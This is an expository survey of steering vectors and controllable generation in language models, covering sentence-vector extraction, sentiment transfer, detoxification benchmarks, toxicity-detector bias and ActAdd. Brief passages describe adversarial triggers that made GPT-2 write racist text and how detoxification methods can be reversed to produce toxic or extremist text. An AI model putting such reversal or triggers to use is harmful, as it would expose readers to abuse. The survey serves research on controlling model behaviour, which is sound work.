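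Models such as BERT could already turn text into vectors that were useful for many tasks, and the researchers were interested in whether a pretrained language model could do the reverse, acting as a general-purpose decoder. *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani and Suresh, 2020) gives the example of translation from Kurdish to English, for which few translated sentences exist. Developers would only have to train a small Kurdish encoder to produce the right vectors, and a frozen English model would turn them into English. The 2019 paper left out the encoder and tested only whether suitable vectors exist.

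### One vector per sentence in an LSTM

The language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far, called the state. The largest had two layers of 1,024 units and a state of 4,096 numbers. Subramani and colleagues added the same vector z to the state at every step, because information added only at the start would fade as the sentence went on. They kept the model's weights fixed and searched for the z that made the target sentence most probable. They then had the model generate a sentence from z alone and compared it with the target.

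They trained models of three sizes on news text, once with 10 million sentences and once with 50 million, and tested them on 100 sentences outside the training data. The table shows the share of tokens that matched the target when z was as long as the model's state.

| Units per layer | Length of z | 10 million training sentences | 50 million training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,024 | 28.5% | 64.5% |
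| 512 | 2,048 | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Larger and better-trained models reproduced more. For the best model, halving the length of z lowered the match to 75%, and doubling it did not improve the match. Long sentences were harder to reproduce than short ones, and after one wrong token a model rarely produced another correct one.

The vector z could store some arbitrary text, but for longer sentences it relied on what the language model had learned about English. The researchers tested this with strings of randomly chosen tokens. The largest model reproduced many short strings, but its performance dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. By contrast, recovery was almost perfect for sentences from TED talks, which are very different in style from news.

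Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, almost completely failed to find the vectors, with BLEU scores no higher than 1. An older technique, nonlinear conjugate gradient, worked, but Subramani (2026) recalls in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, a retrospective on this work, that it was very slow and hard to run on graphics processors, which limited adoption. The 2019 experiments also didn't try to control any attribute of the text.

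The optimization problem disappeared when Subramani and Suresh moved from LSTMs to GPT-2, a better language model, in 2020. Adam was enough to optimize z. When they added z to the token embeddings and at every layer, GPT-2 reproduced sentences with an average BLEU of 98.8.

### How to extract a steering vector

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed that one layer was sufficient, and gave the vectors the name "steering vectors". Their method starts from a target sentence x and a chosen layer of GPT-2:

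1. Draw a random vector z of 768 numbers, the length of the activations in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2.
2. Run GPT-2 on the target sentence and add z to the activations at the chosen layer, either at the first position only or at every position.
3. Compute the log-probability of the sentence, log p(x|z) = log p(x₁|z) + log p(x₂|x₁, z) + …
4. Calculate the gradient of this sum with respect to z and take a step in that direction, z ← z + α ∇log p(x|z). GPT-2's weights stay as they are.
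5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 500 times.

To use the vector, one gives GPT-2 only a beginning-of-sentence token, adds z in the same place, and takes the most likely token at each step until the model ends the sentence. Under the original definition, z is a steering vector for x only if this procedure reproduces x exactly.

This method does all its optimization for one known target sentence before generation starts, so generating the text takes hardly more computation than usual. PPLM, by contrast, has to compute new gradients before every token.

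Subramani and colleagues tested the method on 256 sentences of up to 128 words from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The version of GPT-2 they used has 12 layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step that processes each position separately. The table shows how well GPT-2 reproduced the sentences with the vector in different places.

| Where the vector is added | Positions | BLEU |
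|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | All | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First only | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | All | 100.0 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward step | First only | 99.25 |
| Every layer | All | 100.0 |
| Every layer | First only | 91.72 |
| Just before the output head | All | 6.72 |

Adding the vector once, at the first position of layer 6, worked almost as well as adding it everywhere. This is possible because the change alters the keys and values that later layers store for the first position, and every later token can attend to those.

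Subramani and colleagues attribute the poor result at the output head, the matrix that produces the logits, to the model's very low capacity above that point. A fixed vector added just before the head also changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every position, so it can favor the words of the sentence but has little influence on their order. They suggest that methods acting on the output, such as DExperts, might improve if they changed hidden states instead. That is less clear, because DExperts computes a new adjustment for every token, while the vector that failed here was fixed.

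The paper recommends the middle of the network, but many layers worked well. When the vector was applied at all positions, every layer from 2 to 9 scored above 98, and only the two ends of the network scored very poorly. Reproducing a sentence is also a different task from changing a behavior. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that in current models the best layer depends on the behavior and sometimes on the model. For sycophancy it was near the middle, but for refusals it was layer 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model.

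To find out how long the vector had to be, Subramani and colleagues also optimized shorter ones, which a fixed random matrix expanded to 768 numbers. BLEU was 43.43 with 192 numbers, 83.29 with 384, 93.93 with 576 and 100 with the full 768. Vectors of every length recovered short sentences, and the drop in BLEU came mainly from long sentences. Steering vectors are not a good way to store text, since by the paper's estimate a full vector takes up 1,536 bytes, while a 128-word sentence takes 896 bytes as ordinary text.

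The researchers also compared their method with a learned prompt, in which the optimized vectors are placed before the text as if they were tokens. On sentences from books, one prompt vector reached a BLEU of 81.7, ten reached 98.7, and fifty reached 98.5, so even fifty did not match a single vector inside the network. The gap may be partly due to how long the optimization ran. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) allowed up to 5,000 steps instead of 500 and reproduced 80-token passages from one input vector with Pythia-160M, a model not much larger than this GPT-2, although they accepted 99% accuracy as success.

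### What exact recovery proves

Subramani and colleagues repeated the test for memorization. GPT-2 reproduced sentences from books best, followed by sentences of the same kind with their tokens shuffled, and then random tokens. The gap between random tokens and the rest was relatively larger when the researchers added the vector only at the first position. In the 2020 experiments, the error on random tokens had been five times that on real sentences.

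Real sentences should be easier than random text because the vector only has to supply what the model can't predict. Singling out one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16 bits of information. If the model has a perplexity of 40 on ordinary English, that falls to about 5 bits. By this rough calculation, the same vector should cover about three times as many tokens of English as of random text.

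Kuratov and colleagues measured this on a much larger scale. With one input vector, the frozen Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The two texts contained almost the same amount of information, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits. The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was for the model and hardly at all on whether it made sense.

Exact recovery therefore proves that one vector can carry a whole sentence into a frozen model, but not that the vector represents the sentence's meaning in a form the model could use for anything else. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Progressive Cramming*, with the kind of vectors Kuratov and colleagues had used. They first showed that 99% accuracy was too lenient a standard. Kuratov and colleagues had scored each token given the correct preceding text, so a mistake did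 not affect the tokens after it. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue from its own output, its average accuracy on the 1,568-token passages fell from 99.96% to 40%. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target one token at a time, moving on only when the model reproduced everything so far without error. With this method, the model perfectly reproduced 1,438 tokens on average.

Tarasov and colleagues then placed these perfectly reconstructing vectors in front of ordinary test questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, even though the model could still read the original text. When the model had to write out its answers, it failed almost completely. They conclude that a vector can achieve perfect reconstruction through "brittle steering", by overriding the model's normal computation. Their vectors were at the input and encoded far longer texts than the 2022 vectors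 did, so the finding may not fully apply to the earlier work. Still, a BLEU of 100 is not by itself evidence that a steering vector captures meaning, and that evidence must come from other experiments.

### Changing the sentiment of a sentence

The most important of those experiments for controllable generation was sentiment transfer. Shen and colleagues had shown that subtracting averages works on the codes of an autoencoder, and Subramani and colleagues applied the same method to steering vectors. They took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from the Yelp reviews, extracted a steering vector for each sentence, and averaged the vectors within each group. To make a negative sentence positive, they extracted its steering vector and added λ times the difference between the positive and negative averages. GPT-2 then generated a sentence with the resulting vector added at the seventh attention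 layer, at the first position only.

The vector arithmetic takes little compute, but each vector must be found by optimization. The offset requires 200 optimizations, and every sentence to be rewritten requires one more, whereas an autoencoder encodes a sentence in a single pass.

The paper's examples show what happens as λ grows.

| λ | "the taste is excellent!", made negative | "the desserts were very bland.", made positive |
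|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" | "the desserts were very tasty." |
| 2.0 | "the taste is unpleasant." | "the desserts were very tasty." |

Small shifts often didn't change the output, probably because GPT-2 always chose the most likely token. The output could change only when a shift was large enough to make a different token the most likely. Subramani and colleagues found a region around each sentence's vector where the model still generates that sentence.

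At higher strengths the method tended to repeat words and phrases, and it could also drop content from the original sentence. "The food is fresh and the environment is good" became "the food is bad" at λ = 2, which drops the environment, and "the food was produced in the past" at λ = 2.5, which drops the opinion too. "I highly recommend this place!" did not change up to λ = 1.5, then became "i was very disappointed". Changes from negative to positive were more fluent and accurate than the reverse. In the DExperts experiments, steering towards negative text was easier, but there the model was continuing a text and could change its tone halfway.

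For the full comparison on Yelp, the researchers varied λ from 0.25 to 10, measured accuracy with a classifier, and computed BLEU against the source sentence. The steering vectors performed about as well as Shen and colleagues' cross-aligned and denoising autoencoders, and remained competitive when only 10 labeled sentences per class were used. Neither measure detects clumsy English, so the scores mostly don't reflect the repetition at high λ.

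The paper also acknowledges that systems based on machine translation did significantly better than both steering vectors and autoencoders, though those systems were evaluated on a different test set and had access to the training data. They treat negative and positive reviews as two languages and learn to translate between them. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2020) had already found that such a system outperformed the earlier models of Hu and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues. It credited more powerful networks, in particular their use of attention, which the earlier models generally lacked. One of that paper's baselines turned many negative reviews into "I love this place", and so scored well on accuracy and perplexity but poorly on BLEU.

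Subramani and colleagues call their sentiment transfer "fully unsupervised". The word is common in this literature and means that the method needs no pairs of sentences with the same content and opposite sentiment. The method still needs labels. Extracting the vectors doesn't use them, but the sentiment direction comes from averaging the vectors of 100 sentences labeled positive and 100 labeled negative.

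They also tested the method on 19 tasks from StylePTB, a collection of small grammatical and stylistic edits. With λ = 0.25, it scored 0.774 for emphasizing an adjective, against 0.263 for a fine-tuned GPT-2, and 0.819 for moving a phrase from the front of a sentence to the back, against 0.398. These scores are weak evidence of control because they use BLEU-1, which counts matching single words and ignores their order. A system that returned its input unchanged would score well on edits that keep nearly all the words, and in the sentiment examples even λ = 0.5 usually left the sentence unchanged. On other StylePTB tasks, fine-tuned models scored far higher than this method.

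### Signs of a shared structure

The sentiment results suggest that the sentence vectors share some structure, since averaging a hundred of them would produce noise if each were an arbitrary code. The paper reports several other tests for this structure.

To test whether the same sentence always leads to roughly the same vector, Subramani and colleagues extracted eight vectors for each of 64 sentences from books, starting from different random points. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence. In a two-dimensional map of 20 of the sentences, the vectors formed 20 separate clusters. The average of a sentence's eight vectors also reproduced it almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 99.4.

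Kuratov and colleagues found the opposite with vectors at the input. Vectors for the same 64-token text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, and in every case they examined, moving in a straight line from one to another produced errors along the way. The two studies differed in model, text length and where the vector was placed, so it isn't certain which of these matters. Averaging vectors this scattered would be much less promising, and the clusters found in 2022 should count as a finding only about short sentences and a middle layer of GPT-2.

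Another test used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The researchers measured the angle between the steering vectors for the two sentences in each pair, then checked whether ranking the pairs by angle matched the human ranking. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement.

| Representation of the sentence | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| Average of GPT-2's final activations | 25.9 |
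| Average of GloVe word vectors | 42.5 |
| Average of BERT's final activations | 47.3 |
| Steering vectors, layer 7 | 52.1 |
| SBERT, trained on labeled pairs of sentences | 77.0 |

The vectors thus contain more information about meaning than a simple average of the same model's activations. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the vectors do more than encode a string of tokens, although a purpose-built system performed much better. Middle layers again gave the best results, and the differences between layers were clearer than in the recovery test.

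Subramani and colleagues also decoded points on the line between two vectors. One line ran from "all was hot and good" to a complaint about a turkey sandwich that was "kinda blah". GPT-2's output 70% of the way along called the sandwich "pretty darn good", so the subject had changed before the sentiment. Another line began with a restaurant called Four Peaks, passed through "four years ago" and ended with a remark about being young. The researchers suggest that the space may encode something about time. It is at least as likely that "four years ago" appeared because it is a common phrase beginning with "four", and two lines are too few to tell which explanation is right.

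Sampling was the least successful test. Subramani and colleagues took 4,000 steering vectors from Yelp sentences, calculated the mean and variance of each of the 768 numbers, and drew 24 new vectors at random from the corresponding normal distributions. Only 5 produced full sentences, and the other 19 produced single words or short phrases, such as "wine" and "nomnomnom". Drawing each number independently ignores any relation between them, so the result doesn't rule out a better way of sampling. It does show that usable vectors don't fill the space evenly. A variational autoencoder uses a KL penalty to make random points decode to sentences, but steering vector extraction includes nothing similar.

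Later work suggests that the structure also depends on details of the optimization. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) studied a method that reproduces a text from two learned vectors, one at the start of the input and one repeated at all the other positions. Paraphrases of a text clustered more clearly in the repeated vector than in the first one. Reconstruction became much worse when the researchers forced the first vector to resemble a standard representation of the text's meaning, but not when they required only that similar texts have similar vectors. Many different vectors can reconstruct the same text, and some organize texts by meaning better than others.

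### From a sentence to a trait

A steering vector in the original sense is specific to one sentence. The vector for "the taste is excellent!" makes GPT-2 write those words, so it does not help a user who wants a cheerful paragraph about another subject. The averaged offset is closer to what that user needs, because the same offset changed many sentences that were not used to compute it.

Even so, Subramani and colleagues always added the offset to the vector of an existing sentence, so GPT-2 reproduced a particular text with one property changed, as the autoencoders had. They don't report the effect of adding the offset alone while the model continues an ordinary prompt, which is how people now use steering vectors. It is also unclear whether the effect lasts beyond a sentence, because the vectors came from short reviews.

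PPLM had already steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment in 2019 by changing its activations, so Subramani's retrospective is too broad in saying that this work first showed that steering towards a concept during generation is possible. The work was new in applying a fixed offset between two averages, a method familiar from autoencoders, to a pretrained language model without further training. Subramani also notes that "steering vector" has since come to commonly mean a vector for a concept or attribute. Most later methods take such vectors directly from the model's activations, which avoids a separate optimization for every sentence. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) did this with as few as two samples.

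The 2022 paper presents its method as controllable text generation and has no experiments on safety. Its ethics statement lists removing offensive content as a possible use, along with style transfer and summarization. It warns that the method can't guarantee the removal of toxic content, even with an offset from toxic to non-toxic text, and that others could use it to generate toxic text. It also advises against using the method in high-stakes settings.

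## How well these methods reduced toxic text, and at what cost

The PPLM, GeDi and DExperts papers all tested detoxification, which became the usual safety task for controllable generation. The task was convenient because researchers could treat toxicity as one more attribute and already had large collections of online comments labeled for toxicity.

### First tests of PPLM and GeDi

Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on labeled comments and had PPLM follow its gradient in reverse to make the text less toxic. Some prompts were adversarial triggers, strings of mostly unrelated words that a search procedure had optimized to make GPT-2 write racist text. The others were single words naming an ethnic or religious group. Four volunteers labeled the generated text as toxic or not.

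| Prompt | Samples | GPT-2 | With PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adversarial triggers | 500 | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| "Asians" | 50 | 10% | 6% |
| "Jews" | 50 | 12% | 4% |
| "Blacks" | 50 | 8% | 10% |

The drop for the triggers is far too large to be chance, and PPLM achieved it without reranking. One reason may be that PPLM can edit the keys and values stored for the trigger, which weakens the cause of the racist text. For the group names, the results changed by one to four texts out of 50, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test therefore showed that PPLM could counter a particular attack, but gave little evidence about its effect on ordinary prompts.

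Krause and colleagues trained a GeDi guide on similar comments and used it to steer GPT-2 XL. They took their prompts from toxic comments and kept the ones that another classifier was unsure about, hoping to provoke aggressive text without starting from explicit abuse. Human raters scored 100 texts per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic). With GeDi, the average fell from 1.45 to 1.17, and the rating for linguistic quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4. A guide trained without GeDi's extra classification loss did about as well on toxicity, at 1.13. Every model chose the most likely token at each step, so each prompt produced only one text, and the results don't show how often random sampling would have produced something toxic.

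### A benchmark for rare failures

To measure such failures, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale used by Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 77,000 of the prompts were not toxic by themselves.

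Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. In the benchmark, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, which leads to two measures:

- Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
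- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures reflect a model's worst output rather than its typical output. GPT-2's toxicity probability was 48% on non-toxic prompts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance of toxicity in each of 25 continuations would produce this figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. Even 2.6% is high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which used the same prompts and detector on a much larger model, says that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be very problematic.

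Gehman and colleagues used the benchmark to compare several kinds of control. The table gives their results on non-toxic prompts.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.51 | 48% |
| Control code for non-toxic text | 0.49 | 44% |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | 0.48 | 43% |
| Bonus for non-toxic words | 0.46 | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic pages | 0.37 | 23% |
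| PPLM | 0.32 | 17% |

Blocking words did little to reduce toxicity because text can be toxic without containing any word on the list. The control code did poorly too, though Korbak and colleagues later got good results from a similar label. Their model saw labels throughout pretraining, whereas GPT-2 here saw them only after pretraining, on only about 150,000 documents.

The benchmark also tested CTRL, whose users could try to reduce toxicity only by choosing the Wikipedia code. Without a prompt, that code made the text much less toxic. With the non-toxic prompts, however, CTRL's toxicity probability was 44% under the Wikipedia code and 50% under the code for general web text, so the prompt largely outweighed the code.

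### DExperts against the earlier methods

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts and competing methods on 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model. They had fine-tuned the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They used a larger GPT-2 model to measure perplexity.

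| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 |
| Further training on non-toxic pages | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |

DExperts reduced toxicity most and raised perplexity much less than GeDi did. Part of GeDi's high perplexity may come from its recommended settings, which apply CTRL's repetition penalty even to common words. When Krause and colleagues tested GeDi, they applied the same penalty to the uncontrolled GPT-2, so the penalty could not put GeDi at a disadvantage.

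An anti-expert alone reduced toxicity more than GeDi did, but it made the text less fluent and less varied. Small experts worked as well as large ones, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.302. DExperts reduced this figure from 0.525 to 0.293 for a version of GPT-3.

Human raters also found DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's, but by a smaller margin. When they compared pairs of continuations, they judged DExperts' less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's, and found the two equally fluent. The smaller margin is consistent with the table because the raters saw randomly chosen continuations, most of which were probably harmless, while the automatic measures depend on the most toxic of 25.

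### Why PPLM's gain nearly vanished

PPLM was the best method in Gehman and colleagues' test but had almost no effect in Liu and colleagues'. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which Dathathri co-wrote, found an effect between these two. All three tests used non-toxic prompts from the same benchmark.

| Test | Continuations per prompt with PPLM | Sampling with PPLM | Average maximum toxicity, without and with PPLM |
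|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 10 | Ten likeliest tokens | 0.51, 0.32 |
| Welbl and colleagues | 25 | Nucleus | 0.47, 0.37 |
| Liu and colleagues | 25 | Nucleus | 0.527, 0.520 |

Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM because it was so slow, but the full 25 with the uncontrolled GPT-2. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one. If every prompt carried the same risk, going from 25 continuations to 10 would lower GPT-2's toxicity probability from 48% to 23% without any detoxification. Prompts differ in risk, so the real effect is smaller, but it clearly favored PPLM. PPLM also benefited from sampling only from the ten most likely tokens, which excludes most rare words. The uncontrolled model used nucleus sampling, which considers as many tokens as it takes to reach 90% of the probability.

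These differences can explain much of the good result in 2020, but neither they nor the choice of measure can explain why there was almost no effect in 2021. Under the same assumption of equal risk, halving GPT-2's rate of toxic continuations would have lowered Liu and colleagues' toxicity probability from 52% to about 31%.

Liu and colleagues tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts instead of 10,000, again because of its running time, but the smaller sample matters little here. Maximum toxicity varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of roughly 0.007. The reported improvement is the same size and could be due to chance, but a drop of 0.1 would have been easy to detect.

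The remaining possible causes are the classifier and the tuning. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for a larger GPT-2, and they chose the step size and number of updates from trials on only twenty prompts. Welbl and colleagues used the same number of continuations and the same kind of sampling, and found that PPLM cut toxicity probability from 44% to 25%. PPLM's true effect on ordinary prompts is probably closer to that reduction than to either extreme.

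The contrast with Dathathri and colleagues' own test has a simpler explanation. Their triggers made 63.6% of individual GPT-2 texts toxic, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. They also measured the share of texts that were toxic, and a method that occasionally fails can do very well on that measure, whereas on the benchmark even one failure in 25 counts against it.

### Filtering, and the limits of the detector

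Welbl and colleagues also tried simpler methods on their own 1.4-billion-parameter model. One method generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate toxicity classifier rated safe, or the one with the lowest toxicity score if none was. This reduced toxicity probability from 44% to 5%, a much larger improvement than PPLM's. Training the model only on web pages with low Perspective scores reduced it to 17% under the strictest threshold, and combining the two methods reduced it to 1%.

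At that point it was no longer clear how well the automatic scores measured toxicity. Welbl and colleagues had human annotators rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, deliberately oversampling texts with high scores. The annotators agreed that the methods had reduced toxicity, but they judged that most of the texts Perspective API still scored above 0.75 after strong detoxification were harmless.

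A toxicity detector's flags become less reliable as toxic text becomes rarer, even if the detector itself doesn't change. Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 99, and 90 of those flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 2 toxic texts in 1,000, the detector flags about 12, and only about 2 of those flags are correct. A further fall in the number of flags would then mostly reflect the loss of harmless text that the detector wrongly flags.

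The errors also followed a pattern. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Reducing the automatic score further would therefore partly teach the model to avoid the subject of gay people.

The benchmark's short continuations created further errors, because cutting a text off after 20 tokens can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like an insult. Welbl and colleagues repeated their tests with up to 100 tokens and complete sentences and found similar overall results.

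### Text by and about minority groups

Toxicity detectors were trained on comments in which the names of minority groups often appeared alongside abuse. They also gave higher toxicity scores to text in African-American English. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering data with such a detector could remove text by African-American authors and make models worse at handling African-American English.

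Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the perplexity of detoxified models on tweets. The test sets included non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, equivalents with the same content in African-American English, and tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification greatly raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended, but also raised it somewhat on harmless tweets in White-aligned English. The researchers attribute part of that second increase to the methods having learned from comments, not tweets. That doesn't explain why the increase was larger for African-American English, since both sets were tweets.

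Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with other data. Before filtering, their model's loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). After filtering, it was higher on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, and had the largest increase. Filtering also widened an existing gap between tweets in African-American English, which had a loss of 5.53 before filtering, and tweets in White-aligned English, which had a loss of 4.77.

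Filtering also made models worse at predicting text in general. The most strictly filtered model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Annotators still found its text almost as grammatical and comprehensible as before, so fluency ratings would not have revealed the decline.

Even loss can miss a bias, as Welbl and colleagues proved for methods that discard failures. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

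−ln(ε)/n.

If a badly biased filter accepts only 1% of texts about women, those texts could become up to 100 times rarer in the output. Yet for a 100-token text, the bound on the change in loss is only 4.6/100, or 0.046. Good average loss is therefore weak evidence that a detoxified model treats groups equally.

### Human ratings and better classifiers

Welbl and colleagues argued that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off, and called for definitions of different kinds of toxicity, each with its own test set. They also recommended human evaluation, which could give a different result from automatic scoring. In one experiment, they prompted their model with tweets in the two dialects, before and after filtering. The automatic figures below are toxicity probabilities, and the human ones are average ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

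| Model and measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, automatic | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered, automatic | 22% | 14% |
| Unfiltered, human | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, human | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The detector found more toxicity in text generated from African-American English prompts, both before and after filtering. Human annotators found no clear difference between the dialects. The human ratings are imprecise, with 100 samples per setting, but they suggest that much of the apparent gap came from the detector.

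Human annotators also disagreed about what was toxic. Agreement between Welbl and colleagues' annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instructions did not specify whether to count sarcasm, quotations of abusive language, neutral reports of violence, or rudeness towards Nazis as toxic. About 62% of the annotators said at least once that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

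Liu and colleagues added human ratings to their evaluation because of the detector's known biases. They hoped for systems that users could adapt to their own experience of language. For instance, some groups have reclaimed slurs that would be offensive from anyone else. DExperts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, so a community could plausibly label enough examples itself, although a small group of annotators would also pass on its own biases.

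### Reversing the control

Each of these methods can also increase toxicity. Liu and colleagues wrote that any controllable detoxification method has this problem, and gave the automatic generation of extremist texts as an example.

The danger a steering method adds depends on what an attacker could already do. Anyone with GPT-2's weights can train it on toxic text. Gehman and colleagues did this for comparison, and the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 48% to 77%. Steering saves that attacker some effort. The added risk is greater for a model available only through an API, because DExperts works with only the probabilities of likely tokens. The provider can't stop an attacker from reversing the method to produce toxic text by keeping the weights secret, but it can stop returning those probabilities.

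### From offensive language to harmful requests

The papers from 2019 to 2021 mostly dealt with cases where a user types something innocent and unexpectedly receives abuse. Their measures of toxicity covered insults, threats, obscenity and hateful language. Welbl and colleagues pointed out that these measures left out subtle stereotypes, false medical information and disinformation meant to mislead voters.

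Many current safety evaluations test how a model responds to harmful requests. Maini and colleagues, for example, reported in 2025 how many harmful requests succeeded after further training. Polite, well-written instructions for making a poison would clearly fail such a test but would probably receive a low toxicity score. A refusal that quoted an insult might receive a high score.

Gao and colleagues still used toxicity as a measure in 2025, when they tested whether putting Wikipedia's domain name in front of a text changes what a model writes. Toxicity remains convenient for studying control because an automatic detector can score thousands of samples. But DExperts' original anti-expert, trained on rude comments, would do little to make a model refuse a polite request for dangerous instructions. The pairs of base and chat models that researchers later used in the same formula are better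 suited to that task, because the difference between them includes learned refusals.

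## What activation steering after 2022 took over and what it added

The steering vectors of 2022 needed up to 500 optimization steps for every sentence. In 2023, researchers found they could run a language model on two contrasting texts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and use the difference to steer the model on unrelated prompts. Much of this work came from people concerned with AI safety, who applied the method to traits such as honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

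### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, called their method ActAdd. (The same paper also appeared under the title *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.) To make GPT-2 XL write more lovingly, a user takes the following steps:

1. Choose two opposite prompts, "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one extra space.
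2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations just before a chosen layer, such as layer 6.
3. Subtract the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", position by position.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient c, the control strength, which is usually between 3 and 15.
5. Run the model on the actual prompt, add the result to the activations of the first few tokens just before the same layer, and let the model continue as usual.

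Without the vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With it, the continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The edit changes only the first few positions, but it affects later tokens through attention, as the 2022 vectors did.

The subtraction was necessary. When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" alone, GPT-2 XL generated text calling the other person "the most awful human being". Subtraction probably helps because the activations for any short prompt contain much that is unrelated to its meaning, and most of that cancels when the activations for a similar prompt are subtracted.

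ActAdd does more than add an extra word to the prompt. One test compared two versions of a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", both added at layer 20. One version used the activations from layer 20, and the other used the raw token embeddings, which no layer had processed. The embeddings made the text hardly any angrier, so most of the effect came from what the first 20 layers had computed.

Some vectors failed, including one built from a prompt about following the word "goose" with a scream, which produced garbled text instead of that behavior. Adding a fixed vector may work better for making a mood or subject more prominent than for conveying a conditional rule, though one example isn't enough to show this. The successful examples were also selected by the researchers, who tried various prompt pairs and printed the most compelling of three completions.

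### Three formulas for changing activations

ActAdd looks much like its two main predecessors when the formulas are side by side. PPLM repeatedly updates an edit to the stored keys and values:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where g is the gradient of the attribute model's score. For sentiment transfer, Subramani and colleagues added a sentence's own vector z and an averaged offset to the activations h:

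h ← h + z + λ(mean of target vectors − mean of source vectors)

ActAdd drops the sentence vector and needs no averages:

h ← h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two contrasting prompts. All three methods keep the weights frozen and use one number (α, λ or c) to set the strength. They differ mainly in where the added vector comes from.

| | PPLM (2019) | Averaged offset (2022) | ActAdd (2023) |
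|---|---|---|---|
| How the user finds the vector | Gradient of an attribute model | Optimize one vector per sentence, then average | Subtract the activations for two prompts |
| Reuse on other prompts | None, since every token needs a new edit | The offset is reusable, but each sentence needs its own vector | The same vector works on many prompts |
| Data | A word list, or labeled texts for a classifier | 10 to 100 labeled sentences per class | One pair of prompts |
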